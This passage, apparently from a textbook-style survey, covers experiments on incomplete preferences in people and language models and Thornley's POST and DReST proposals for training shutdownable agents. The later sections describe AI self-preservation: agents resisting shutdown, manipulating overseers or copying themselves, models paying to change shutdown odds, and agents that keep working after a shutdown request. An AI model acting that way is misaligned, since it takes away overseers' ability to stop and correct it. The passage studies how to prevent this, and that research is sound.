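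This works like the small-improvement test. Suppose a student is indifferent between the urns when Urn A has 40 winning balls. She should choose Urn A when it has 45, because it is better than before, and Urn B when Urn A has only 35. If her preferences are complete, she should therefore use the random device at most once. Now suppose she thinks Urn B might have anywhere from 33 to 47 winning balls, and she follows the unanimity rule. She has no ranking when Urn A has 35, 40 or 45 winning balls, so she may use the device all three times.

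Cettolin and Riedl excluded 20 of the 55 students for making plainly bad choices in the first or last row, such as preferring Urn B to a certain win. Among the other 35, 23 percent never used the device, 29 percent used it once and 48 percent used it at least twice. Most of those who used it repeatedly did so in consecutive rows, as we would expect if each held a range of beliefs. The results were similar with all 55 students included, although it is a little worrying that more than a third got the easiest questions wrong.

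Cettolin and Riedl considered two other explanations for repeated use of the device. One is that students treat neighboring probabilities as practically the same. The same students also compared 33 lotteries with sure amounts, and only 3 of the 17 repeat users were insensitive enough for this to explain their choices. The other is that students make mistakes when two options are close in value. To test this, Cettolin and Riedl ran a second experiment with 50 students and replaced Urn B with a sure €7.50. The options should have been close in value just as often, but 90 percent of the students whose choices entered the analysis used the device at most once.

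A third experiment, with 53 students, raised the prize for Urn B to €20. If our student values money in proportion to its amount, an Urn B with 33 winning balls is worth as much to her as an Urn A with 44, and an Urn B with 47 is worth as much as an Urn A with about 63. She should therefore be undecided when Urn A has 45, 50, 55 or 60 winning balls. As predicted, students used the device at higher winning probabilities than before. They also used it more often, 2.6 times on average instead of 2.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

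### Wanting to randomize

Some people may use a random device because they prefer randomizing, which doesn't require a gap in their preferences. Suppose Rosa can bet on which of two shapes is larger, and she thinks the probability that it's the left one is between 0.4 and 0.6. If she judges each bet by its worst case, each gives her a 0.4 chance of winning. Tossing a coin to decide which bet to make gives her an even chance whichever shape is larger, so she strictly prefers the toss even though her preferences are complete.

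Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, added an experiment to distinguish incomplete preferences from a liking for randomizing. According to Halevy and colleagues, it measured how much people would pay to randomize, since someone who merely can't rank the options has no reason to pay. Of the participants who had shown the puzzling pattern, about half behaved as if they had incomplete preferences and about a third as if they liked randomizing. The rest fitted both explanations. About half of all participants had shown the pattern, so only about a quarter of all participants clearly fitted incomplete preferences.

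Halevy and colleagues tested 218 people with bets like Rosa's, using 12 pairs of shapes. In each round, a subject could choose either bet or randomize between them with any probability. For each bet separately, she also stated the known chance of winning the prize that she considered just as good. She could give a range instead of a single number, and a random device then chose between the bet and any known chance within that range. Someone with a definite probability in mind should give two single numbers that add up to 1, and should randomize only if both are 0.5.

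Subjects randomized in 63 percent of rounds. In 32 percent of these rounds their answers fitted an exact tie, and in another 38 percent they fitted a taste for hedging like Rosa's. In the remaining 30 percent, or about 19 percent of all rounds, the answers fitted no complete preference in the very broad class the test allows. Halevy and colleagues treat the last figure as a lower bound, because people with gaps in their preferences can also give answers that fit complete preferences.

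Two of the pairs illustrate the difference between a tie and a gap. One was a pair of squares and the other a pair of rectangles, with almost the same areas in both pairs. People were about equally good at betting on the larger shape, with 58 percent correct for the squares and 55 percent for the rectangles. But half of them gave 0.5 for both bets on the squares, while only 18 percent did so for the rectangles. For the rectangles, 54 percent gave at least one range, compared with 32 percent for the squares. Comparing two squares means comparing one length, while a rectangle can be wider but shorter than another. Row has a similar difficulty comparing speed and safety, except that the shapes have a correct ranking by area.

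### Saying "I don't know"

Nielsen and Rigotti let people say outright that they could not rank two options. Their 639 main subjects, recruited online, compared gambles that depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 if the word was a verb and $14 if not. Subjects made 50 comparisons in which they could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same" or say that they didn't know. They also made the same comparisons in a version that forced them to choose.

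Nielsen and Rigotti gave people a reason to answer honestly by telling them that an algorithm would learn from their answers and then pick a gamble for them in a comparison they would never see. The algorithm ignored any comparison where a subject said she didn't know, so an uncertain subject had no need to invent a preference that might distort the algorithm's choice.

Thirty-nine percent of subjects answered "don't know" at least once, but these answers occurred in only 2 to 3 percent of comparisons. Subjects who gave any averaged 3.3 in 50 comparisons, and the most anyone gave was 17. Ties were somewhat more common, at 4.5 percent.

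People might have used the two answers interchangeably, so Nielsen and Rigotti recruited another 200 subjects and hid some of the payoffs. In the table below, x and y are different amounts between $0 and $20 that the subjects didn't know. The first amount in each gamble is the payoff if the word is not a verb. Percentages may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Comparison | Ranked one higher | Exactly the same | Don't know |
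|---|---|---|---|
| ($14, x) and ($14, x) | 5% | 93% | 3% |
| ($14, x) and ($8, x) | 94% | 4% | 3% |
| ($14, x) and ($14, y) | 13% | 51% | 36% |
| First pair of long formulas | 46% | 6% | 48% |
| Second pair of long formulas | 39% | 11% | 51% |

Most people recognized that two identical gambles were tied even when they didn't know x, and they easily ranked $14 above $8. They said "don't know" mainly when the missing information mattered. In this version, 76 percent gave that answer at least once.

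The answers also fitted the theory of incomplete preferences reasonably well. In that theory, someone who can't rank a gamble against a reference gamble shouldn't rank the reference above a third gamble that pays more than the first in both outcomes. When subjects ranked this third gamble against the reference, 87 percent of their rankings put it above the reference. Unranked gambles also tended to differ more from the reference than tied ones did, so people seemed to find large trade-offs harder than small ones.

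Halevy and colleagues object that the payment scheme doesn't guarantee honest answers, and that subjects who wanted to randomize had no way to make the algorithm do it for them. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that some subjects might have found a way to gain from misreporting, but point to several signs that people answered honestly. For example, 86 percent of the time, when people stated a strict preference, it matched their choice between the same gambles in the version that required them to choose.

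### How common are gaps?

The other 14 percent of those choices were reversals, and Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these may reveal gaps in people's preferences that they didn't know they had. On that reading, 98 percent of their subjects have incomplete preferences. As evidence, they note that people reversed their choices most often between options that others said they couldn't rank, with correlations of about 0.8.

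The 98 percent figure is weak evidence, however, because random mistakes would produce nearly the same result. Each person stated a strict preference in about 45 comparisons. If everyone had complete preferences but had a 5 percent chance of accidentally reversing each choice, about 90 percent of people would reverse at least one. An error rate of 5 percent is plausible, since subjects failed to rank one gamble above another 11 percent of the time even when it paid more in both cases. The correlation is also inconclusive, because people may both make more mistakes and say "don't know" more often when a comparison is hard.

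Other estimates vary widely too. Nielsen and Rigotti's review includes early experiments by Michèle Cohen and colleagues in which about 10 percent of people were undecided, and a study by Robin Cubitt and colleagues in which 87 percent said at least once that they were unsure. These experiments used different options and incentives, so better measurement would not produce a single figure for the share of people with gaps in their preferences. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that forced choices probably approximate people's tastes fairly well when the options are simple amounts of money. Assuming completeness in such cases will seldom cause large errors, but the answers to the long formulas suggest that this may not be true for complicated options.

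The experiments with urns and shapes had only two outcomes, winning a prize or not, and everyone presumably prefers to win. People could rank the outcomes but not the bets, because they had no definite probability in mind. Column was in the same position earlier, when it considered a range of values for the probability that Row puts a high weight on speed.

Nielsen and Rigotti tested whether uncertain beliefs also explained their results by telling about 300 further subjects the exact probabilities. The share with at least one gap hardly changed, at 37 percent, which suggests that these subjects' attitude to risk was imprecise. An imprecise attitude to risk is closer to Row's situation than uncertain beliefs are, although Row's two criteria conflict even without risk. Choices between real goods, such as the headsets that Costa-Gomes and colleagues studied, are closer still, because one headset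 can be better in one respect and worse in another.

### Asking a language model to choose

Forced choices have the same limits when the subject is a language model. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong in which successive GPT models came closer to satisfying textbook axioms of rationality. But consistent choices are not evidence of complete preferences. An agent that has no exchange rate between speed and safety, but always takes the safer option when it can't rank two, will answer every question without contradicting itself.

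Inconsistent choices are also hard to interpret, because the order of the options may affect the answer. Suppose a researcher asks a model to choose between A and B many times, naming A first in half the questions, and the model picks each option half the time. The model may be indifferent, have a gap and pick at random, or pick whichever option comes first. The researcher can tell these apart by introducing A+, a slightly better version of A. Each column heading in the table names two options, and the entries show how often each kind of model would pick the first of them if the researcher varied their order in the questions.

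| | A rather than B | A+ rather than B | A+ rather than A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie between A and B | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gap between A and B | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Always picks the first option | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Identifying a gap takes more than one column. The middle column distinguishes a gap from a tie, and the last column distinguishes a gap from an effect of order. The test is reliable only if the model notices the improvement and otherwise makes no mistakes. It also misses gaps where the model chooses by a fixed habit, such as taking the safer option. Letting the model answer "I don't know" might reveal some of these gaps. As with people, the researcher would then have to check that the answer reflects a gap rather than, for example, training that rewarded caution.

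These tests also matter for common knowledge. If a model's choices depend on order or wording, another player who knows how it ranked two outcomes in one conversation may not be able to predict how it will rank them in the next.

### Knowing what the other player wants

Experiments with people often show each player how much money the other stands to win, but the payoffs in a game are supposed to represent everything a player cares about, which may include more than money. In the ultimatum game, for example, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money. The other can accept the offer or reject it, and rejecting it leaves both with nothing. If it were common knowledge that both care only about their own money, the second person would accept any positive offer and the first would offer very little. Albayaydh and Zhao note that the first experiments, by Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze in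 1982, contradicted this prediction.

Responders who reject money evidently care about something besides money, such as fairness. A generous offer is harder to interpret. Suppose a selfish proposer has 10 to divide and thinks everyone would accept 4 but only half of responders would accept 1. Offering 1 earns her 4.5 on average, while offering 4 earns her 6. She offers 4 because she doesn't know the responder's preferences. A fair-minded proposer who knew them exactly might make the same offer.

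This kind of uncertainty could easily disrupt Moore and Repullo's staged mechanisms. In the earlier example, a buyer who has falsely announced "low" quality faces a challenge from the seller, pays a fine of 9 and may then buy the item for 6. Refusing to buy would leave him only 1 worse off on average. If the item is worth nothing to the seller, his refusal would cost her 24, because she would pay 9 instead of receiving 15. A buyer who resents the challenge might accept his smaller loss to punish the seller.

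The seller gets 10 if she lets the lie pass. If she thinks the buyer will retaliate against a challenge with probability s, she expects to get 15 − 24s from challenging, so she should challenge only if s is below 5/24, or about 21 percent. Lying gains a selfish buyer 4 if she doesn't challenge and loses him 1 if she does, compared with 0 for telling the truth, so he should be honest only if he thinks she will challenge with a probability of at least 80 percent. This means he has to be fairly confident that she is fairly confident that he won't retaliate, so the mechanism can fail even if neither player would ever retaliate.

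According to Albayaydh and Zhao, several studies find that language models reject low offers too, unless they are told to act as purely rational maximizers. How closely they resemble people depends on the model and the prompt. An agent therefore can't work out another agent's preferences just from how much money that agent can make. It also needs to know something about the other agent's model and instructions.

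### Language models that negotiate

Albayaydh and Zhao ran experiments with two small language models, llama-3.1-8b-instant and llama-4-scout. Each agent's instructions gave its numerical value for every outcome, so the preferences they specified were complete. These preferences were also private, because no agent could see another's instructions.

In one task, two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. The first agent valued A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the second had the opposite values. If the first agent gets a units of A and b units of B, their combined value is 300 + a − b. The maximum is 400, when the first agent gets all of A and the second gets all of B. An even split of both goods looks fair but gives 300, a quarter less than the maximum.

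The agents negotiated by talking freely, by following a fixed format for offers and replies, or by following that format while a program checked their messages and sent back any that broke the rules. Each combination of model and negotiation method had 30 trials. The table gives the average share of the maximum value that the agents achieved in trials that ended in a deal.

| | Free conversation | Fixed format | Fixed format with checking |
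|---|---|---|---|
| llama-3.1-8b-instant | 75.3% | 75.8% | 78.2% |
| llama-4-scout | 76.1% | 83.5% | 82.8% |

With the values above, an even split would score 75 percent, so the smaller model did little better. A score of 83.5 percent corresponds, for instance, to the first agent getting 67 units of A and 33 of B. The checking program made results less variable, especially for the smaller model, but did not consistently raise the average.

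If the agents' values had been common knowledge, both would have known that they could gain by trading A for B. But the experiment can't show that private preferences caused the loss, because it had no version in which the agents knew each other's values. Each agent may have failed to find out what the other wanted, or may have known and still preferred a split that looked fair. Albayaydh and Zhao report that models in a 2024 study by Davidson and colleagues often accepted offers that were worse for them than an available alternative, which suggests that poor reasoning can also contribute to such losses.

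Another possibility is that training made the models agreeable. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that an agreeable agent might concede too early or accept the other side's view of the problem. If so, the values in its instructions are not its only preferences, and neither the researcher who wrote them nor another agent that learns them can assume that the agent acts only on those values.

In free conversation, the program that checked the smaller model's transcripts for agreement counted 27 deals in 30 trials. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three supposed failures and found that two were in fact agreements in which an agent had not used the word "accept" in the expected way. In another task, three agents had to agree on how to divide five jobs, and they succeeded in only one of 24 attempts. Albayaydh and Zhao suspect that their setup was partly responsible, so these failures are weak evidence about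 the models' ability to anticipate each other.

### Language models that bid

The auction task depended much less on what the agents knew about each other, because truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in a sealed-bid second-price auction. Albayaydh and Zhao describe three bidders with values such as 40, 65 and 90. If all three bid truthfully, the bidder who values the item at 90 wins and pays 65.

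In both models' trials, the bidder with the highest value won all 30 auctions. The winning llama-4-scout bidder bid exactly its value every time, while the winning llama-3.1 bidder did so only once. The llama-3.1 winner's bids ranged from 75 to 100 and averaged about 1 below its value. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that some agents can still be dishonest when a mechanism makes honesty the best strategy.

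The smaller model's errors probably didn't affect whether it won or what it paid. If the next-highest bid was about 65, any bid from 75 to 100 would have won at the same price. In a closer contest, the same errors could have lost it the item or made it pay more than the item was worth. So the item always went to the right bidder partly because the top two values were far apart.

The larger model's perfect honesty is also less impressive than it looks. It bid 90 every time, so the winner's value must have been 90 in every trial, and the 30 trials amount to one case repeated 30 times. The model could also have bid 90 just by repeating a number from the instructions. An auction in which the winner pays her own bid would be a better test, because a bidder who bids her value can never make a profit. To bid well, she has to consider what the others are likely to want, so knowledge of their preferences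 matters.

The study covers only two small models from the same family, so it can't show how common either kind of behavior is. But it illustrates a risk for companies that let AI agents trade. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that replacing the model behind an agent could change how the agent bids without any sign of this in the rules or the message format. An operator who checked only whether the right bidder won would have seen no difference between these two models.

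## Agents trained to leave some outcomes unranked

The shutdown problem is how to build capable AI agents that let people switch them off. An agent can usually achieve more of almost any goal by running longer, so it may have a reason to hide its misbehavior, manipulate its overseers or copy itself to another server. The off-switch game addresses this problem by making a robot unsure what a person wants. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have no preference about when they are shut down, so that they would allow shutdown even if training had given them the wrong goals.

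The proposal starts from two theorems, one by Nate Soares and colleagues and one by Thornley, which show that under mild-looking conditions an agent with complete preferences will rarely be neutral about when it shuts down. Suppose such an agent could have a short or a long trajectory, where a trajectory is everything it does and experiences until shutdown. The agent is neutral only if the two tie exactly, and any small improvement to the long trajectory then gives it a reason to resist shutdown. An agent with a gap between the two trajectories, meaning that it leaves them unranked, can still lack a preference after such an improvement.

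Thornley therefore suggests a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, and none between trajectories of different lengths. For example, a POST agent that earns money for a user prefers a short trajectory that earns $5 to a short one that earns $2, but ranks neither against a long one that earns $3, or even $3 million. The gaps in Row's preferences are smaller, since Row does not rank (1, 2) against (3, 0) but would prefer (3, 2) to (3, 0).

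### Preferences as patterns of choice

Thornley defines preferences by behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. A preference relation, by contrast, does not determine how a player chooses between incomparable outcomes.

Row's habit of always taking the safer of two incomparable options is a preference by Thornley's definition but not by the other. An agent that considers X better than Y but picks Y by mistake one time in a hundred has a preference by the other definition but not by Thornley's. That is acceptable for Thornley's purpose, since the danger comes from what an agent does.

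An agent may choose at random between two options whether it has a gap or a tie, so Thornley adds the small-improvement test to distinguish them. By that test, an agent that satisfies POST has gaps, because it chooses at random between a short trajectory and either of two long ones, but always takes the better long one when choosing between those two.

### From random choice to allowing shutdown

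Thornley argues that a competent agent in the real world is never certain how long it will run. Each of its options is a lottery that gives some probability to every possible length, and POST doesn't directly cover choices between such lotteries. POST alone therefore doesn't imply that the agent would choose at random whether to resist shutdown. The argument that the agent will allow shutdown has three steps.

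*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) proves the first step, that an agent satisfying POST has preferences only between lotteries that cover exactly the same lengths. If two lotteries have no length in common, the agent has no preference between any result of one and any result of the other. A condition called Negative Dominance then implies that the agent has no preference between the lotteries themselves. This is close to the rule for lotteries that Bonatti and colleagues proposed.

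Lotteries that share only some lengths need a different argument. Suppose there are three equally likely states of the world and six options with these results.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
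| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

Option A is better than B in two states and incomparable to it in the third. The same is true of B and C, and so on down to F and A. If being better in two states and worse in none were enough for a preference, the agent's preferences would form a cycle. Thornley and colleagues assume that they never do. They also assume that if the agent had any preference between partly overlapping lotteries, it would prefer one lottery to another whenever the first was never worse and was better with a high enough probability. Adding more states extends the argument to any probability threshold below 1, so the agent has no preferences between partly overlapping lotteries.

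The second step adds the assumption that an agent with no preference between several lotteries will not give anything up to make one of them more likely. In Thornley's example, a customer who likes all the flavors on an ice cream shop's prize wheel won't bribe the seller to bias the spin. Together with the first step, this assumption implies Neutrality, which means that if one option is at least as good as another at every possible length, and better at some length, the agent chooses the first option whatever the probabilities of the lengths.

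| | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Chance of late shutdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximized its average would resist. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because resisting costs it a paperclip at either length.

In the third step, Thornley assumes that an agent chooses at random among its undominated options. A neutral agent therefore never resists when resisting is costly, as the table defines it. Thornley argues that resisting is almost always costly, because it uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the idea as removing one source of resistance, the wish to last longer for later gains. An agent that valued resisting for its own sake could still resist.

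The conclusion depends on the assumptions. To support the one about bribes, Thornley and colleagues prove that an agent that violates it gives something up to change the odds. The agent could have made the same change without giving anything up, by choosing differently where it now chooses at random. They still call the overall argument "somewhat speculative".

### Filling the remaining gaps by design

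An agent that is neutral about when it is shut down is like Row, with its earnings under early and late shutdown as the two criteria. Neutrality doesn't determine which option to choose when one earns more under early shutdown and the other earns more under late shutdown. Suppose one option earns $1 by the early shutdown date and nothing after it, while another earns nothing by that date but $3 if the agent keeps running. A useful agent should normally choose the second, even though an early shutdown would leave it with nothing.

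Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, from further assumptions such as transitivity. Under this condition, the agent adds up the expected utility of each option at every possible length, ignoring how likely the lengths are. If a dollar counts equally at both lengths, the first option scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second 0 + 3 = 3. This is a completion of Row's preferences with equal weights, except that the designer chooses the weights by training the agent to be indifferent between certain lotteries. As a result, Thornley notes, the preferences of such agents are complete in deployment. Gaps remain only between options that cover different sets of lengths, and a competent agent never faces a choice between such options.

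Thornley also discusses cases where resisting isn't costly in the required sense. Suppose the paperclip agent takes surviving an attempt to resist as evidence of its own power, and so expects 10 paperclips in that case instead of 2. Resisting is then worse if shutdown comes early and better if it comes late, so Neutrality doesn't apply. Under Neutrality+ with equal weights, the agent would prefer to resist, because 0 + 10 is greater than 1 + 3. Thornley replies that surviving after hardly trying to resist would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting. In his example, this effort raises its chance of surviving past the first date only from 10 percent to 10.01 percent.

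### Training agents to choose at random

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it, doesn't teach it to choose randomly. When an agent can see everything relevant about its situation, at least one of the best policies always involves no randomness. Thornley and colleagues therefore hide the agent's earlier choices from it and reward it less for repeating them. They call this method Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST).

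Their agents move around small grids and collect coins. In the main example, a run ends after four moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The best coin it can reach is worth 2 without the button and 3 with it. The agent plays the same grid 64 times in a row without knowing which round it is in. In round i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is 0.9, N is how often the agent has already chosen the current length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect at that length.

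Suppose the agent takes the best coin in both of the first two rounds. It earns 1 in the first round, and in the second it earns 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95, if it repeats the first round's length and 0.9^−0.5, or about 1.05, if it switches. Alternating would earn more, but the agent can't tell the rounds apart. If it presses the button with probability p in each round, it repeats the length with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is lowest at p = 1/2. Thornley and colleagues prove that for any series of more than one round, every policy that maximizes this reward chooses each length equally often and collects as much as it can at each.

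The experiment used ten agents trained with DReST and ten default agents rewarded only for the value of the coins they collected. Neutrality here is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 if it is equally likely to choose either of two lengths and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen.

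| | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Default agents | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| DReST agents | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The default agents nearly always pressed the button, while the DReST agents pressed it about half the time. The DReST agents became useful about as quickly as the default agents. In eight other grids, the DReST agents were again almost perfectly neutral and about as useful as the default agents.

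The usefulness score doesn't count the coin value an agent gives up by being neutral. Ignoring the small discount for delay, an agent that always presses the button and takes the best coin collects 3, while one that presses it half the time averages 2.5. Thornley and colleagues chose this measure deliberately, because rewarding the total would teach the agent to prefer the longer run. In practice, designers may not know m for complicated tasks. When Thornley and colleagues left m out, neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither run length offered more than ten times as much as the other.

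These experiments trained a separate agent for each grid, so no single agent made all the choices needed to distinguish a gap from a tie. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. The DReST networks scored about 0.75 on both measures and were 11 or 18 percent more useful than default networks, depending on the training algorithm. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing randomly made the DReST networks overfit less.

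### Tests on language models

Cullen and colleagues also trained a language model, and a later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports results for two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each training prompt described a task, such as writing a policy memo, and offered a better and a worse result at each of two lengths. After training, both models gave almost no probability to the worse results and split the rest about evenly between the two lengths.

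A harder test measured whether the models would accept lower scores to influence when they were shut down, an option the training prompts had never offered. In one prompt, a model drafting a mayor's speech has a 60 percent chance of early shutdown with a score of 4, and a 40 percent chance of late shutdown with a score of 9. It can change the odds to 30 and 70 percent, but the scores then fall to 3 and 8. This raises the average score from 6 to 6.5 but lowers the score for both early and late shutdown, so a neutral model would leave the odds alone.

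| | Neutrality, before and after training | Average probability of paying to influence shutdown, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.009 → 0.998 | 62% → 30% |
| Llama | 0.709 → 0.999 | 42% → 23% |

If training had only made the models more random, the last column would have moved toward 50 percent. Llama's figure started below 50 percent and fell further, so the models seem to have learned something closer to Neutrality. But Neutrality requires the probability of paying to be zero. A model that sampled its answers and paid 30 percent of the time would have about a 97 percent chance of paying at least once in ten independent opportunities. The result looks much better for an operator who always takes the model's most likely answer. That answer was to pay on more than half of prompts before training and on fewer than 1 percent after.

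Real requests to shut down seldom come with stated odds. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests agents more realistically by inserting a shutdown request into a recording of an agent's work. The agent can check that the request is genuine, and then stops or carries on. Agents that carry on sometimes say they are putting the task first.

Neutrality may not be enough to pass a test of this kind. Thornley's theorem concerns agents that people can shut down unless the agent uses resources to prevent it. If the agent has to stop itself, and stopping takes a little effort that could have gone into the task, then stopping leaves it worse off however long it runs before shutdown. Thornley notes that a neutral agent never accepts a loss to bring shutdown forward, so it would carry on unless it also wanted to follow the instruction.

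### Trades that leave an agent worse off

John Wentworth and David Lorell object that agents with incomplete preferences play strictly dominated strategies, meaning they do worse than they could have by their own standards. For example, suppose an agent that satisfies Neutrality but not Neutrality+ holds a contract that pays 4 under early shutdown and 1 under late shutdown, written (4, 1). A trader makes it two offers.

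1. The trader offers (1, 2) for (4, 1). The agent doesn't rank them, so it tosses a coin.
2. If the agent accepted, the trader offers (3, 0) for (1, 2). The agent doesn't rank these either, and tosses again.

One time in four, the agent accepts both offers and ends up with (3, 0), a dollar less at either length than it started with. If the trader could keep repeating each offer, and the agent tossed a new coin every time, this loss would become almost certain.

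In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) replies with a rule that lets the agent avoid this loss. The agent compares whole plans and never follows one that is strictly worse than another it could have chosen earlier. Accepting both offers is worse than accepting neither, so an agent that accepts the first must refuse the second. The agent ends up with (4, 1) or (1, 2), and ranks neither above the other.

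Petersen proves that agents following this rule never choose a dominated plan, including under uncertainty if they plan by backward induction. Without the rule, backward induction can fail even if the agent considers each acceptable later choice separately. The proofs don't require transitive preferences, only that no chain of "at least as good as" comparisons containing a strict preference leads back to where it started.

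Thornley similarly answers that an agent can make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, because an agent's current preferences shouldn't depend on options it has already given up. Thornley replies that a designer only needs agents that can stick to a plan. However, DReST gives agents no practice at this, because it works by hiding their earlier choices of length.

### Whether repeated choices fill the gaps

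The rule that protects the agent also makes it look as if it has lost a preferential gap. After the first trade, the agent always chooses (1, 2) over (3, 0), which counts as a preference under Thornley's behavioral definition. If this happened in enough trades, the agent might come to behave as if it had complete preferences, and might then resist shutdown. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern.

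In a section written with Eric Chen, Petersen replies that following through on an arbitrary choice is different from having a preference. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water may set off toward either. Once it is walking, we can predict where it will end up, but both destinations were acceptable to it at the start. Similarly, the agent that refuses (3, 0) is carrying out one of two plans that were equally open to it.

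This reply works only if the agent foresaw its options. If the offer of (3, 0) comes as a surprise, the agent still refuses it because it gave up (4, 1), but no original plan covered the choice. For such cases, Petersen proves that the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far the gaps in the agent's preferences can fill, and that some sets of options always remain unranked. In the example, giving up (4, 1) rules out (3, 0) but not (5, 0.5), which is incomparable to both (4, 1) and (1, 2).

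The limit may be loose for an agent that satisfies POST, because an agent that could shut down after any of a thousand steps has at least a thousand mutually incomparable trajectories. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ avoids the difficulty in deployment because it ranks the contracts. With equal weights, (4, 1) scores 5 and each of the others scores 3, so the agent refuses the first trade. The dispute about trades therefore matters most for designs that leave unranked some of the options an agent actually faces.

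### Dealing with others who know about the gaps

The training experiments tested one agent at a time, so the following is inferred from the definitions and theorems. Suppose Row is a trained agent whose two payoffs are its earnings in dollars under early and late shutdown. If it is common knowledge that Row satisfies only Neutrality and chooses at random between incomparable options, Column knows that Row might choose either Fast or Careful, but not how often it chooses each. Column's best choice depends on that frequency, so Column would need to know Row's test results as well as its preferences.

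Neutrality+ with equal weights makes Column's choice predictable, because Column chooses Fast in every equilibrium. Row is indifferent if Column is certain to choose Fast. If there is any chance that Column is careful, Row chooses Fast, and Column would then do better to choose Fast too.

Anyone who knows an agent is neutral knows that threatening to shut it down is pointless. Suppose a blackmailer demands a dollar and threatens to raise the chance of early shutdown from 10 to 90 percent. Paying would leave the agent a dollar poorer whether or not it is shut down early, so it refuses. The agent's operator can't use shutdown as a threat either, but can use penalties that lower the agent's earnings for a given shutdown time. Thornley suggests, for example, that people could pledge to stop trading with agents that resist.

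The same indifference lets a rival pay a small sum to make an agent's early shutdown more likely. Suppose an agent would earn its user nothing if shut down early and $2 if shut down late, and the chance of late shutdown is 90 percent. A rival offers $1 for access that would reduce this chance to 10 percent. The agent accepts, because it earns a dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late. The user's average earnings fall from $1.80 to $1.20, though the agent is no worse off by its own preferences. A user might therefore want to keep the agent's neutrality secret from competitors, while anyone who might need to shut the agent down would want its neutrality to be common knowledge.

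A trader who knows about gaps can also influence an agent that follows Petersen's rule. The rule prevents a loss on both criteria, but the trader decides which incomparable options to offer. If the agent tosses a coin each time it hears an offer, the trader can repeat the offer of (1, 2) until the agent gives up (4, 1). An agent that decides once and keeps to its decision is harder to influence.

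Bargaining does not necessarily fill the gaps in Row's ranking. Row has no reason of its own to fill them in the game with Column, because announcing a weight would lead to one of the equilibria worked out earlier, and Row ranks none of their results above (3, 0) or (1, 2). Column does have a reason to bargain, because it gets 2 when both are fast and only 1 when both are careful. Suppose both would otherwise be careful, and Column offers Row a payment of t before the first shutdown date to choose Fast. Row's result would then be (3 + t, t), which Row prefers to (1, 2) only if t is at least 2, more than the 1 Column would gain. Row might accept a smaller payment by chance, but the agreement would then fix Row's action without giving Row a ranking of the two results.

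## Simulated vehicles, vessels and drones that plan with partly ranked goals

Thornley's agents acquire gaps in their preferences through training, whereas engineers who program vehicles and vessels usually write the preferences down and can leave gaps on purpose. Zanardi, Zardini and colleagues developed a way to do this in *Posetal Games* (2021). Each player scores outcomes on several metrics, such as collision avoidance, clearance and speed, and the priorities among these metrics form a partially ordered set, or poset. The researchers demonstrated the method with simulated autonomous vehicles that choose from finite sets of trajectories, and found two conditions on preferences that guarantee a pure equilibrium.

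### From priorities to a ranking of actions

In a posetal game, outcome Y is at least as good as outcome X if, for every metric on which Y scores lower, Y scores higher on a more important metric. Lercher and colleagues illustrate this rule with the two robots in a corridor. Their top priority is to avoid a collision. Clearance and staying inside the permitted area are both less important, and neither is ranked above the other. Suppose the other robot's path is fixed and the scores are as follows.

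| Trajectory | Collision | Clearance | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collide | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Squeeze past | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Leave the area | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Leaving the area is better than colliding because, although it scores lower on area, it scores higher on collision, which is more important. Leaving and squeezing past are incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other. Leaving scores lower on area, and the two tie on collision, the only metric that could outweigh area. Squeezing past scores lower on clearance. The two outcomes would still be incomparable if leaving the area by a centimetre gained the robot a metre of clearance, because the rule ignores the size of a difference.

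If no metric had priority over any other, this would be the rule Row uses for speed and safety. If every metric had a place in a single order, the ranking would be lexicographic, meaning each metric would matter only when the options tie on all the more important ones.

### Planners that need a complete order

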